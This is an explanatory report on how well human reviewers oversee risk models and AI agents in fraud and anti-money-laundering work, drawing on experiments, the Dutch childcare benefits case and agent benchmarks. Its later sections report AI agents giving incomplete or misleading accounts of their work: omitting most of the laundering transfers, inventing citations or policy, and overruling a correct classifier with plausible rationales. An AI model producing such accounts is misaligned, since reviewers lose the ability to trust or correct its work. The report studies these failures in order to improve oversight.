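A reviewer who always accepts a recommendation to close an alert is right 98.8% of the time. She misses a reportable case about once in every 87 alerts, and she will rarely learn which ones, because customers don't complain about closed alerts and most launderers have no reason to draw attention to themselves. A mistake may surface if a later alert leads a colleague back to the same customer, and an investigator at the European bank did worry about having to reopen alerts that the model had closed.

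Checking properly also takes a long time. At ten minutes each, reading all 8,650 alerts carefully takes about 1,440 hours, or more than 14 hours for each missed case, even if the reviewer recognises every one. The model was right about almost every alert she reads, so after several hundred it seems sensible to skim, and the risk of skimming any single alert is small. But the 100 wrong closures are a fifth of all the cases that deserve a report. If nobody reads these alerts properly, the team can't catch more than the 80% that the model caught.

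Recommendations to investigate probably make reviewers more sceptical of the model, because seven in ten are wrong and reviewers usually conclude this when they read the file. Those reviewers could still trust the same model when it recommends no investigation.

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The 80 students in that experiment had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that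 the instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it was wrong. An airline might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it is a worse result for a bank that employs reviewers to catch the model's errors,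 because the students with the aid did much worse when the aid was wrong.

We can't estimate from the experiment how many errors bank investigators would miss, because the students were steering with a joystick while they watched the gauges, whereas an investigator can read one file at a time. Skitka also did not vary how often the aid failed, so the results don't show that rare failures are harder to catch than common ones. That is still a plausible worry when only one recommended closure in 87 is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises evidence that automation bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

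### Anchoring, deadlines and unequal blame

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or label one sees. The investigator who was influenced by high and low labels is some direct evidence of it in alert review. The interviews by Ogbeide and colleagues provide more, although the labels discussed there apply to countries and don't come from AI. Banks treat money from certain countries as high risk because the Financial Action Task Force, an international standard-setter, has designated them so. One interviewee said questions about this money could become so intense that one started to doubt whether any good business came from those countries. Another would still lack confidence in such a customer's documents after a thorough review. In these accounts the label still affected the decision after the investigator had read the evidence, and a high risk score could well do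 the same.

Deadlines give investigators a reason to accept the advice quickly. Coordinators at the European bank set tight deadlines and track how many alerts each investigator closes and escalates. These counts don't measure whether the decisions were right, so an investigator who accepts every low score will look productive. The pressure at this bank was uneven, however. One investigator described a risk of having too many people for the first 10 to 12 days of the month and then no work for them. Gerlings and Constantiou didn't test whether investigators under more pressure agreed with the model more often.

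Staff are blamed more for missing a launderer than for filing an unnecessary report, because a miss can bring the bank a heavy fine, while an unnecessary report takes some staff time. One interviewee in the survey study said they would file a report if they were not fully sure a transaction was genuine, to "be on the safer side with the regulators". Another, when deciding not to report, always added a document to the customer's file listing every check. All nine interviewees believed in reporting any transaction they did not fully understand. The study interprets this as defensive reporting, which fills the authorities' database with weak reports.

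Fear of blame should therefore make investigators too willing to follow a recommendation to report and more hesitant to follow a recommendation to close. Experience has the opposite effect in the case of the 10,000 alerts, where it teaches reviewers to trust "close". Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is held responsible for a wrong closure. At the European bank, investigators were held responsible even though they could see the score. But if investigators expected a low score to justify closing an alert, they would have much less to fear from agreeing with it. Nobody appears to have tested this in a bank.

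Holding people accountable may not be enough to make them check automated systems. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that making some accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found that link only when they looked back through the results, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

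### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The best-documented case of human reviewers failing to correct a risk model comes from the Dutch tax authority. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare and housing benefits, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model did not decide entitlement, so formally an official decided every flagged case.

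Dutch officials reviewing childcare benefit applications received no information about why an application had a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which cites an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who saw only a high score could not tell whether it reflected a questionable claim or the applicant's citizenship.

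The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one of the causes. Amnesty International also describes rules under which a missing signature could cost a family all its childcare benefits, and a requirement that fraud detection recover enough money to pay for itself. Officials could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however minor. These rules would have led to harsh decisions even if officials had distrusted the model.

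A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined how officials handled the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected, about 26,000 of which were for childcare benefits. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases, so they did not act against every application the model selected. This figure doesn't show how often they were right, because by design the study did not assess whether the model had selected the right people or whether individual decisions were correct.

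To test whether officials were harsher on people selected by the model, the researchers compared 600 childcare applications it had selected with 600 that the office had selected because the benefit was large. They found no sign of harsher treatment. When an applicant did not fully answer a request for information, officials could send a reminder before cutting the benefit. They did so in 71 of 221 such cases from the model (32%) and in only 14 of 197 from the comparison group (7%). The largest difference between the groups was that officials more often marked people selected by the model for special handling in future, though this rarely led to another review.

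The comparison can't rule out automation bias. The office regarded the large claims as high risk too, so both groups of applications came with a warning, and the comparison doesn't show how officials would have treated the same applications without one. A better test would have mixed in some randomly chosen applications without telling the officials which ones they were.

The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence that reviewers trusted a model too much. It is stronger evidence that reviewers may be unable to correct a model, even if they don't trust it, when they don't know the reasons for a score and work under rules that punish small errors. The problem of checking such systems outlasted the scandal. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax authority in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (August 2025) to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools.

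### Investigators who ignore or distrust the machine

Bank investigators already dismiss most of the alerts that monitoring software raises, so they don't seem generally deferential to machines. But those dismissals aren't evidence that they would resist a recommendation to close an alert, because they already close most alerts.

Some staff at the European bank also paid little attention to the model or saw its limits. The investigator who admitted to being influenced by the labels ignored the numbers behind them. Another argued that manual investigation gives a broader picture, including where customers live and which shops they use, while the model probably looked only at transactions. That belief gives an investigator good reason to override a score that conflicts with the rest of the file. A coordinator worried that investigators would waste time "scratching their heads" over why an alert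 had scored so high.

Gerlings and Constantiou nevertheless found no lack of trust and no algorithm aversion among investigators or coordinators. They suggest this may be because the model reduced false alerts without interfering with anyone's work. The bank's staff seem more puzzled by the scores than hostile to them, and sometimes indifferent.

Distrusting a tool might not stop an investigator from following its bad advice. The students in Skitka's experiment thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, although they had accurate instruments in front of them. Investigators who tell an interviewer that they don't trust a score may do the same, and those who admit that it influences them may still catch many of its mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to examine their decisions on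 alerts with known answers.

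## When does a human reviewer add something the model lacks, and which cases should reach one?

A human reviewer can improve on a model if she knows, or can find out, a relevant fact that the model lacks. She can also improve on it if she makes different mistakes and can usually tell which of them is right when they disagree. Otherwise, she repeats the model's work more slowly, and many of the decisions she changes will have been right.

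### Facts that are missing from the data

Contextual understanding means knowing things about the customer or about current crime that aren't in the model's data. Suppose a model flags a man who pays in $40,000 in cash every December and almost nothing the rest of the year. An investigator who knows that he sells Christmas trees has an innocent explanation. Similarly, a nearby music festival could explain why a snack bar's takings tripled in one week. An investigator may also have heard about a new scam that doesn't appear in the cases the model learned from.

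A reviewer can also ask the customer about a payment. This matters most when the payment record looks normal. A thief who takes over an account often uses a new device, which a model can detect. If he instead persuades the customer to send the money herself, she uses her own device and password, and a phone call may be the only way to learn what he told her. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, analysts stop 85% of flagged account takeovers and 55% of flagged scams of this kind. Both figures are assumptions, which shows how little anyone has measured here. The experiments described earlier don't show how much a call helps, because the fraud analysts in them couldn't call customers.

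In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and machines, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) express the idea formally. The machine predicts from its data, X, while the person predicts from X and Z, the expertise and information only she has. If Z has no bearing on the case, she is working from the same evidence as the machine.

Z gives human reviewers an advantage only until the model has the same information. Once a bank records that a customer runs a seasonal business, for example, a model can use that fact too. A launderer could also falsely claim to sell Christmas trees, so the reliability of a customer's explanation depends on how well it is checked.

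### Experience without context

Years of experience don't guarantee good judgment of suspicious cases. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) compared 80 bank employees, who had worked in anti-money laundering for an average of 6.7 years, with 75 postgraduate business students who had no such experience. Participants read 12 short descriptions of real cases, half of which had ended in a conviction. They judged whether each case involved suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

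The bank employees were right 50.1% of the time and the students 51.2%. Neither group did noticeably better than a coin toss, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). Both groups were overconfident by about 19 percentage points. When the bank employees said they were 100% certain, they were right only about 65% of the time.

On average, 66% of the bank employees called a case suspicious if it had ended in a conviction, and the same share did so if it hadn't. Their judgments therefore did not distinguish the cases that led to convictions from the others.

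This was a harsh test, because a case can deserve a report and still end in an acquittal. The participants also couldn't open an account history or call anyone, so the experiment tested experience without most of the context. Experience seems to have added nothing under those conditions, which suggests that experienced investigators help largely through what they can find out about a particular customer.

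Ogbeide and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices forecast stocks better than professionals. The explanation offered there was that experience gives people more beliefs about which clues matter, and they may come to rely on weak clues if they rarely learn whether they were right, as in money-laundering work. The polls described earlier, in which anti-money-laundering staff said that company policy shaped their decisions, would fit this explanation. But the polls are not independent support, because they come from the same doctoral project, which Ogbeide (2023) reports in full in *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment*.

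### When review makes decisions more accurate

Suppose a model decides every case and a reviewer can change its decisions. Whether she makes them more accurate depends on three numbers:

- p is the share of cases that the model gets right.
- c is the share of the model's errors that she corrects.
- w is the share of the model's correct decisions that she spoils.

The final decision is right if the model was right and she left it alone, or if the model was wrong and she corrected it. So:

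team accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

The model alone has an accuracy of p. Review therefore helps only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils:

(1 − p)c > pw

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the model's errors and spoils 5% of its correct decisions, and give her 1,000 cases.

| | Model is right 90% of the time | Model is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 30 |
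| Errors she corrects | 50 | 15 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 45 | 48.5 |
| Change in accuracy | +0.5 points | −3.35 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better model gives her fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct decision. With these values of c and w, she stops helping once the model is right more than about 91% of the time. In practice, c may also fall as the model improves, because a reviewer who seldom finds an error has less reason to look for one.

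The condition also shows why context is valuable. A reviewer who changes decisions at random has c equal to w, so she helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time. To improve on a model that is right 97% of the time, she has to change its wrong decisions more than 32 times as often as its right ones. Rereading the same record is unlikely to make her that selective, but learning that there was a festival in town might, at least for the alerts the festival explains.

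### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy treats a missed fraud and a wrongly refused customer as equally bad. To allow for costs, multiply each side of the condition by the cost of the error involved. Review is then worthwhile, before paying the reviewer, if:

(1 − p)c × cost of the model's error > pw × cost of the reviewer's error

This version works for a group of cases in which the model always makes the same decision. If the model approves them all, its errors are missed frauds and the reviewer's errors are refusals of honest customers. If the model refuses them all, the errors are the other way round.

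In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, a study of fraudulent bank account applications, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) set the cost of wrongly refusing an applicant at 5.7% of the cost of accepting a fraudster. They calculated this figure from a target of catching as much fraud as possible while refusing at most 5% of honest applicants, not from measured losses.

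Applying that ratio to the reviewer in the table reverses the answer that accuracy gives in both of the following cases. If the model approves 1,000 applications and is right about 970, she catches 15 of the 30 frauds and refuses 48.5 honest applicants. Accuracy falls by 3.35 points, but those refusals cost only about as much as three missed frauds, so review is well worth having. If the model refuses 1,000 applications and is right about 900, she lets in 50 honest applicants and 45 fraudsters. Accuracy rises by half a point, but accepting the 50 honest applicants offsets only about three of the 45 frauds, so review does more harm than good.

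With a different ratio between the costs of the two errors, the reviewer's savings and losses can be much closer. For the online merchant described earlier, a missed fraud costs three times the price of the order and a blocked honest order costs 0.8 times the price. If the model approves 1,000 orders of $100 each, and 970 of them are honest, the same reviewer saves $4,500 in fraud but loses $3,880 in honest business. That leaves $620 to pay for reviewing all 1,000 orders.

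These are also only the firm's costs. At a ratio of 0.057, one missed fraud counts as much as wrongly refusing 17 or 18 people a bank account, a weighting those people might well reject. Choosing a ratio is even harder for money laundering, because most of the harm from a missed case falls on people outside the bank.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as alert review does. Results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

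Their analysis also found that combining people with AI tended to help when people were better than the AI alone and to hurt when the AI was better. This is to be expected from the condition above, since a reviewer has more correct decisions to spoil when the model is good. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few are very informative about today's language models.

A more encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Los Angeles debt cases in which the debtor never responds and the court can rule for the company that bought the debt. Before it does, staff check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case. The researchers built a language-model assistant that finds the relevant passages, recommends whether each requirement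 is satisfied, and quotes the passages so that a person can check them.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students were randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. They had up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
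|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

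Students with the assistant were the most accurate on six of the seven requirements, but their lead over the assistant alone was only one to three points, which Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. The experiment is strong evidence that the assistant helped the students, but much weaker evidence that their involvement improved on the assistant's own accuracy.

Most of the documents were in order, so accuracy is again easy to misread. Two of the requirements had no defects, so a student who accepted everything would have scored 100% on them. The other five had 89 defects. Based on the reported rates, students alone caught about 67 of them and students with the assistant about 75. Six of the eight extra catches were amounts that didn't match the original claim. Matching those amounts was the only requirement on which the assistant alone was more accurate than the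 students using it.

All the evidence in this study was in the case file, so the students had no private knowledge to contribute. Any improvement they made on the assistant must have come from making different mistakes and noticing some of the assistant's. They caught most of its errors but accepted some that students working alone avoided. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help works best when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. Some financial crime work can be checked quickly in this way. If a draft says that a customer sent $8,000 to a company registered at his own address, an investigator can look up both facts in a minute, although she can't look up whether the payment was suspicious.

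Another experiment compared how well people and language models spot investment fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven models and 1,201 people to advise an investor on one of 12 opportunities. The people were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Most did well on a short financial literacy test, but they weren't professional advisers or investigators.

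The people recommended fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, and the models never did. When the investor pushed back, 16% to 26% of the people dropped their warnings, compared with at most 8% of the models. The true gap is probably smaller, because the people reported on their own answers while another language model rated the models' answers. When that same language model rated the people's written answers, the share of dropped warnings was lower, at 4% to 12% in the version where the investor was enthusiastic from the start.

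The models also endorsed good investments, such as ordinary index and bond funds, less often than the people did (44% of the time versus 78%). They almost never warned against these funds and were usually noncommittal when they didn't endorse them. This general tendency to recommend less may partly explain why they seldom recommended frauds. The frauds were also fairly obvious, and one promised 40% a year with no ups and downs.

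Powdthavee did not test people and models together, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would have corrected the other. It does suggest that an untrained person is a poor safeguard against frauds that are recognisable from the offer itself. A trained investigator would probably do better, but she too has little to add if the text she and the model both see is enough to decide the case.

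### Dividing cases by score

The condition for useful review applies to oversight, in which the machine decides and a person checks. Punzi and colleagues distinguish this from systems in which either the machine or the person decides a case alone. In those systems, if both kinds of error are equally serious, the case should go to whichever is more likely to be right about it.

Many fraud teams approximate this with the two score thresholds that set the review band. Analysts then get the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, and so where there are the most errors to correct. But these cases may be just as hard for the analysts. In the 2021 experiment described earlier, the three analysts got more than a third of their review-band orders wrong when they used the data alone.

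A model can be confident and wrong. A new scam may look like ordinary spending and get a low score, so the system approves the payment and an analyst who has just read about the scam never sees it. Thresholds select cases for review by the model's uncertainty, but it is often more useful to select cases where a fact outside the data could settle the matter and someone can get it in time. For example, a firm could send an analyst every large payment from an elderly customer to a new recipient, whatever its score, because a phone call might reveal a scam.

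A score also doesn't show whether it is safe to leave a group of cases to the machine. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes automating decisions on cases within a range of scores only if recent checks on randomly chosen cases show that the model's error rate in that range is below a limit the firm has set. Analysts would handle all other cases.

Deng tried the method on three public datasets with simulated checks. If the risk had not changed since the checks, the system could decide 84%, 67% and 81% of cases. Analysts would still have to review 24%, 46% and 43%, because they also check some of the automated decisions. Deng proves that past checks can't guarantee today's error rate unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast that rate changes. That assumption is awkward in fraud, where criminals change their methods once the old ones stop working.

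Auto-closure, which the European bank tried, applies the same idea to alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the model recommended closing 8,650 and was right about 8,550 of them. A reviewer who wrongly reopened 1% of the correct closures would have to catch at least 86 of the 100 missed cases to raise accuracy. If a missed case were given the same weight relative to a false alarm as in the account-opening study, catching five would be enough to outweigh the wrongly reopened alerts. But the reviewer would have to read all 8,650 alerts to find the missed cases, so automatic closure may be sensible if staff also read a random sample of the closed alerts.

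### Learning which analyst should decide

Thresholds don't account for differences between analysts. Learning-to-defer methods estimate who is most likely to be right about each case, the model or a particular analyst. Feedzai, the fraud-software company whose researchers worked on the explanation experiments, has developed versions for fraud teams.

The version in the study by Alves and colleagues, called DeCCaF, works in three steps:

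1. A model estimates the probability that each application is fraudulent.
2. Another model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about applications of different kinds.
3. A program divides a whole batch of applications among the model and the analysts so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible and each analyst gets only as many as she can handle.

Dividing the whole batch at once matters because reviewers have limited capacity. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about one application and 90% about another, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for one. A system that takes the applications in order gives Ana the first and leaves Ben with the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ben the first and Ana the second raises the expected number to 1.80.

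The researchers tested DeCCaF on one million artificial account applications modelled on real ones, using teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios that varied the number of alerts and the cost ratio. With the lower alert volume and a cost ratio of 0.057, the classifier alone had a cost of 4.58 per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. Assigning alerts at random reduced this to 4.0, an existing deferral method to 3.63, and DeCCaF to 3.4. DeCCaF did significantly better than the existing method in five of the six scenarios, and the paper reports an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of errors.

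The comparison between deferral methods is informative, but the advantage of having people at all comes partly from the experiment's design. The researchers set up each simulated analyst to do better on average than refusing every flagged application, and they gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts. The experiment doesn't show whether real analysts would be better or worse than the simulated ones.

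*FiFAR*, an earlier Feedzai benchmark (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), had less success with predicting who would be right. It compared methods in 300 scenarios using 50 simulated analysts. With a mixed group of analysts, the simplest method worked best. It refused the highest-scoring applications, assigned the next ones to analysts at random and accepted the rest. Its weighted error score was 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for two methods that modelled each analyst and 918 for the model alone. The researchers suggest that the past decisions contained too few frauds for these two methods to learn each analyst's weaknesses. One of them beat random assignment when all the analysts had simpler and more predictable habits.

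The benchmark also illustrates why a reviewer's independence from the model matters. Some of the simulated analysts relied heavily on the model's score but were individually about as accurate as the standard group. Randomly assigning cases to standard analysts lowered the error score by about 180 from the model's 918. Assigning them to the analysts who relied on the model's score lowered it by only about 100, presumably because those analysts tended to make the same mistakes as the model.

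Sending another case to a busy analyst delays the others in the queue, and even an excellent decision on an instant payment has little value if it comes too late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for delay by penalizing waiting time, so whether a case should go to an expert depends on how long the queue is.

Deferral could also be unfair to staff. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than her colleagues. Alves and colleagues propose also giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare them fairly and the system can detect changes in their performance.

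Money-laundering teams have a more basic problem with these methods. The system has to learn which investigator is most likely to be right from past alerts with known answers, and banks mostly lack those answers. If it were trained on earlier investigators' decisions instead, it would send the most cases to the people who agree with their colleagues, and it would treat the first investigator to recognise a new scheme as wrong.

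## Can investigators oversee AI agents that investigate and write up cases?

Investigators can check most of what an agent writes, but noticing what it left out is much harder. No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors professional investigators catch when they review an agent's cases. The available evidence comes from tests of agents working alone, investigators' opinions of drafted reports, and experiments on how people use model-written analysis in other work.

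### From judging a customer to judging an argument

Suppose a monitoring rule flags a small furniture importer because eleven people it has never dealt with paid it $64,000 in a week, and it sent most of the money abroad the next day. An agent would typically work through the alert like this:

1. It gathers records, such as the account history, the company's file, earlier alerts and news about the owner.
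2. It compares the records with known schemes. Payments from strangers followed by quick transfers abroad are typical of a money mule, but also of a shop collecting deposits for a container of sofas.
3. It weighs the evidence. Regular payments to a shipping firm suggest real trade, while the lack of any earlier payments from the public suggests otherwise.
4. It recommends closing the alert, escalating it or filing a suspicious activity report (SAR).
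5. It drafts the narrative, which explains who moved the money, when, how, and why this is suspicious.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work of drafting SARs among several agents. Conventional machine-learning models first estimate which kinds of crime the records suggest. A planning agent then starts specialised agents, such as one for unusual locations and one for disputed payments, while another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A language model writes the narrative, a further agent checks it against the records and the reporting rules, and an investigator edits the result. Another component masks names and other sensitive details before any text goes to an outside language model.

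When an agent writes up the case, the investigator starts from its conclusion about the importer and has to decide whether the argument holds, instead of reading the records and forming her own view. She can quickly check the $64,000 and the eleven payers against the account, but deciding whether those payments are suspicious takes as much judgment as it would without the agent.

The hardest part of reviewing an agent's draft is noticing evidence the agent missed. Suppose an importer shares an address with three companies whose accounts the bank has already closed. The draft will read equally well whether or not the agent opened the file that shows this. To be sure nothing was missed, the investigator would have to search the records herself, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her.

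### Agents already in use

Firms already sell and use AI agents that investigate and write up cases, but the best-known figures measure speed and savings, not whether the decisions were right. FIS, which sells software to banks, requires an analyst to confirm its agent's findings. The savings of 80% to 98% quoted for its agent at Amalgamated Bank, an American lender, are projections. If they refer to analysts' time, an hour-long investigation would take between just over one minute and 12 minutes. With a 98% saving, the analyst would have little time to do more than read the summary and approve it.

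Starling, a British online bank, has an agent that issues a decision within 17 seconds. The bank has not published how much human review those decisions get. Nobody can read a case file that quickly, so unless a person must approve the decision before it takes effect, the agent is automating the decision and any review comes afterwards.

The consultancy McKinsey reports a cut of more than 40% in human processing time. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the saving came from less copying and typing, which would be a clear gain, or from less reading, which might not be.

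### How much of the evidence an agent finds

The argument for agents is that they can produce more complete and consistent case files, with links to sources. An agent can open dozens of records in the ten minutes an investigator would need to open a few. It can also run the same checks on every alert, whoever is on shift, and attach a source to each statement for the reviewer to check. If all of this holds, the reviewer gets a fuller file than she could have compiled herself and needs less time to check it.

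*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness on 24 real cryptocurrency incidents, including the theft from the exchange Bybit. For each incident, the agent received a few known transfers as clues, searched the incident's records on the public Ethereum blockchain (5.05 million transfers across all 24), and listed the transfers it judged to be part of the laundering. The researchers compared its list with labels from two earlier studies. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, so an outdated model can't explain its failures. It had one attempt per case, with up to 50 rounds of queries.

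The table gives precision and recall for individual transfers, measured against those labels.

| Case | Labelled transfers | Transfers the agent listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCX | 129 | 112 | 100% | 86.8% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.3% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
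| Average of all 24 cases | | | 80.8% | 59.7% |

An investigator who checked all 2,085 transfers on the Bybit list would find about 94% of them correct and might reasonably conclude that the agent did well, because checking those transfers wouldn't reveal that the list omits more than 197,000 others. The agent's error on Bitpoint is safer because it listed hundreds of transfers that didn't belong, which a reviewer could discover by checking a few.

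A reviewer can use the agent's query log to find some omissions. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved all 189 labelled transfers but listed only one, so a reviewer could have found the rest in the log. In the Bybit case, it stopped after retrieving only about 2% of the labelled transfers, so a reviewer would have had to continue the search. Leaving out a transfer is sometimes sensible. Of the 193 labelled transfers that the agent retrieved but didn't list in the Lendf.Me case, 192 had an amount of zero.

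Few bank investigations involve 200,000 transfers, and the agent did better on smaller cases. It retrieved at least 90% of the labelled transfers in 18 of the 24. But on average it listed only about 69% of the labelled transfers it had retrieved. Human investigators might miss more, but Fu and colleagues did not compare the agent with people.

Four models were also run three times each on the Bybit case. GPT-6 Astra listed 52% of the labelled transfers it had retrieved, while three GPT-5.6 models each listed less than 5%. A bank that switches models could therefore get quite different case files from the same records, which weakens the claim that agents make investigations consistent.

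### Citations and counterfactual checks

A source link helps only if the source exists, supports the statement, and contributed to the recommendation. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system that tests all three. For each alert, it retrieves a small bundle of evidence from the bank's policies, the customer's file, the transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. The model has to cite an item from the bundle in every paragraph and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. If it cites an item that isn't in the bundle, or if an amount or date doesn't match, a verifier program rejects the answer and the model tries again.

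The system then runs counterfactual checks, which change or remove a fact and run the model again. If the draft gives the importer's quick transfers abroad as the main reason for escalating, the system can remove those transfers. A model that relied on them should stop citing them and recommend escalation less strongly. If it recommends escalation just as strongly, it probably didn't rely on the reason it gave.

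| | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate response when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Rate of wrong numbers or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
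| Precision of escalations | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Recall of suspicious alerts | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Retrieving the evidence made the largest difference. If a bank lets a language model write rationales without retrieval, its reviewers will have to catch a large number of invented sources. The counterfactual checks helped most in tying the recommendation to the stated reasons, but they still failed to produce an appropriate response in about a quarter of the tests.

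The last two rows matter most for a reviewer. In the full system, 98% of citations were real and 47% of escalations were wrong, so a reviewer who found every citation in order would have learned little about whether the alert deserved escalation. The system's decisions were only moderately better than those of a graph model, which analyses the network of transactions and writes no rationale. That model had 46% precision and 71% recall.

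These figures come from synthetic data. The main dataset contains 20,000 artificial alerts modelled on records from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The researchers also had to create the policy documents and past case notes, and real files are likely to be messier and more contradictory. All the measures are automatic, so they show how easily someone could check a rationale, but not how often investigators would.

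### An agent that overruled the classifier

A fluent rationale can also lead a reviewer away from a correct score. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* compared an agent with the ordinary classifier it was meant to improve on. The test used 60 simulated mobile payments, half of them fraudulent, to which the classifier had given middling scores. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. For each payment, it could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the five inputs that contributed most to it, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the most similar known frauds and legitimate payments. It then gave a verdict with written reasons or escalated the case.

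The classifier alone judged 43 of the 60 payments correctly, and the agent judged 39 correctly. They disagreed on eight. Treated as a reviewer, the agent corrected 2 of the classifier's 17 errors and changed 6 of its 43 correct decisions to wrong ones. With only eight disagreements, this could be due to chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

In all eight disagreements, the classifier called the payment fraud and the agent called it legitimate. The agent let six frauds through and correctly cleared two legitimate payments. Each time it gave the same kind of reason, that the payment was closer to a known legitimate payment than to a known fraud.

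In one example, a withdrawal of 411,566.70 went through an account that had started with a zero balance and received money from nine senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent called that score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could suggest a suspicious pattern. It then relied on the similarity measure to conclude, wrongly, that the withdrawal was legitimate. An investigator who read this rationale would have seen evidence on both sides and what looked like a balanced decision.

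The paper's warning about misplaced confidence is the author's interpretation, because no fraud analysts read the rationales. The experiment also covered only one run of one language model with one set of instructions. The result is still a reason to compare any agent with the simpler model it builds on before paying for the agent. This agent had little chance of doing much better than the classifier, because everything it looked up came from the same data as the classifier's score. An agent that could read customer emails or company registers would have more to add.

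The agent consulted the same four sources in the same order in all 60 cases and repeated one mistake eight times in its reasoning. This consistency is harmful while nobody notices the mistake, but it also makes the mistake easier to find. The author found the pattern by reading the agent's records, which would have been much harder with eight analysts who each had their own bad habit.

The agent never escalated a case, although it could have. The author therefore tried a rule that refers a payment to a human reviewer if the agent disagrees with a classifier score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule flagged two cases, and the agent had got both wrong. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the author wrote the rule after seeing these results. Because the rule relies on disagreement, it also can't catch mistakes that the agent and the classifier share, of which there were 15.

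### Time saved by drafts

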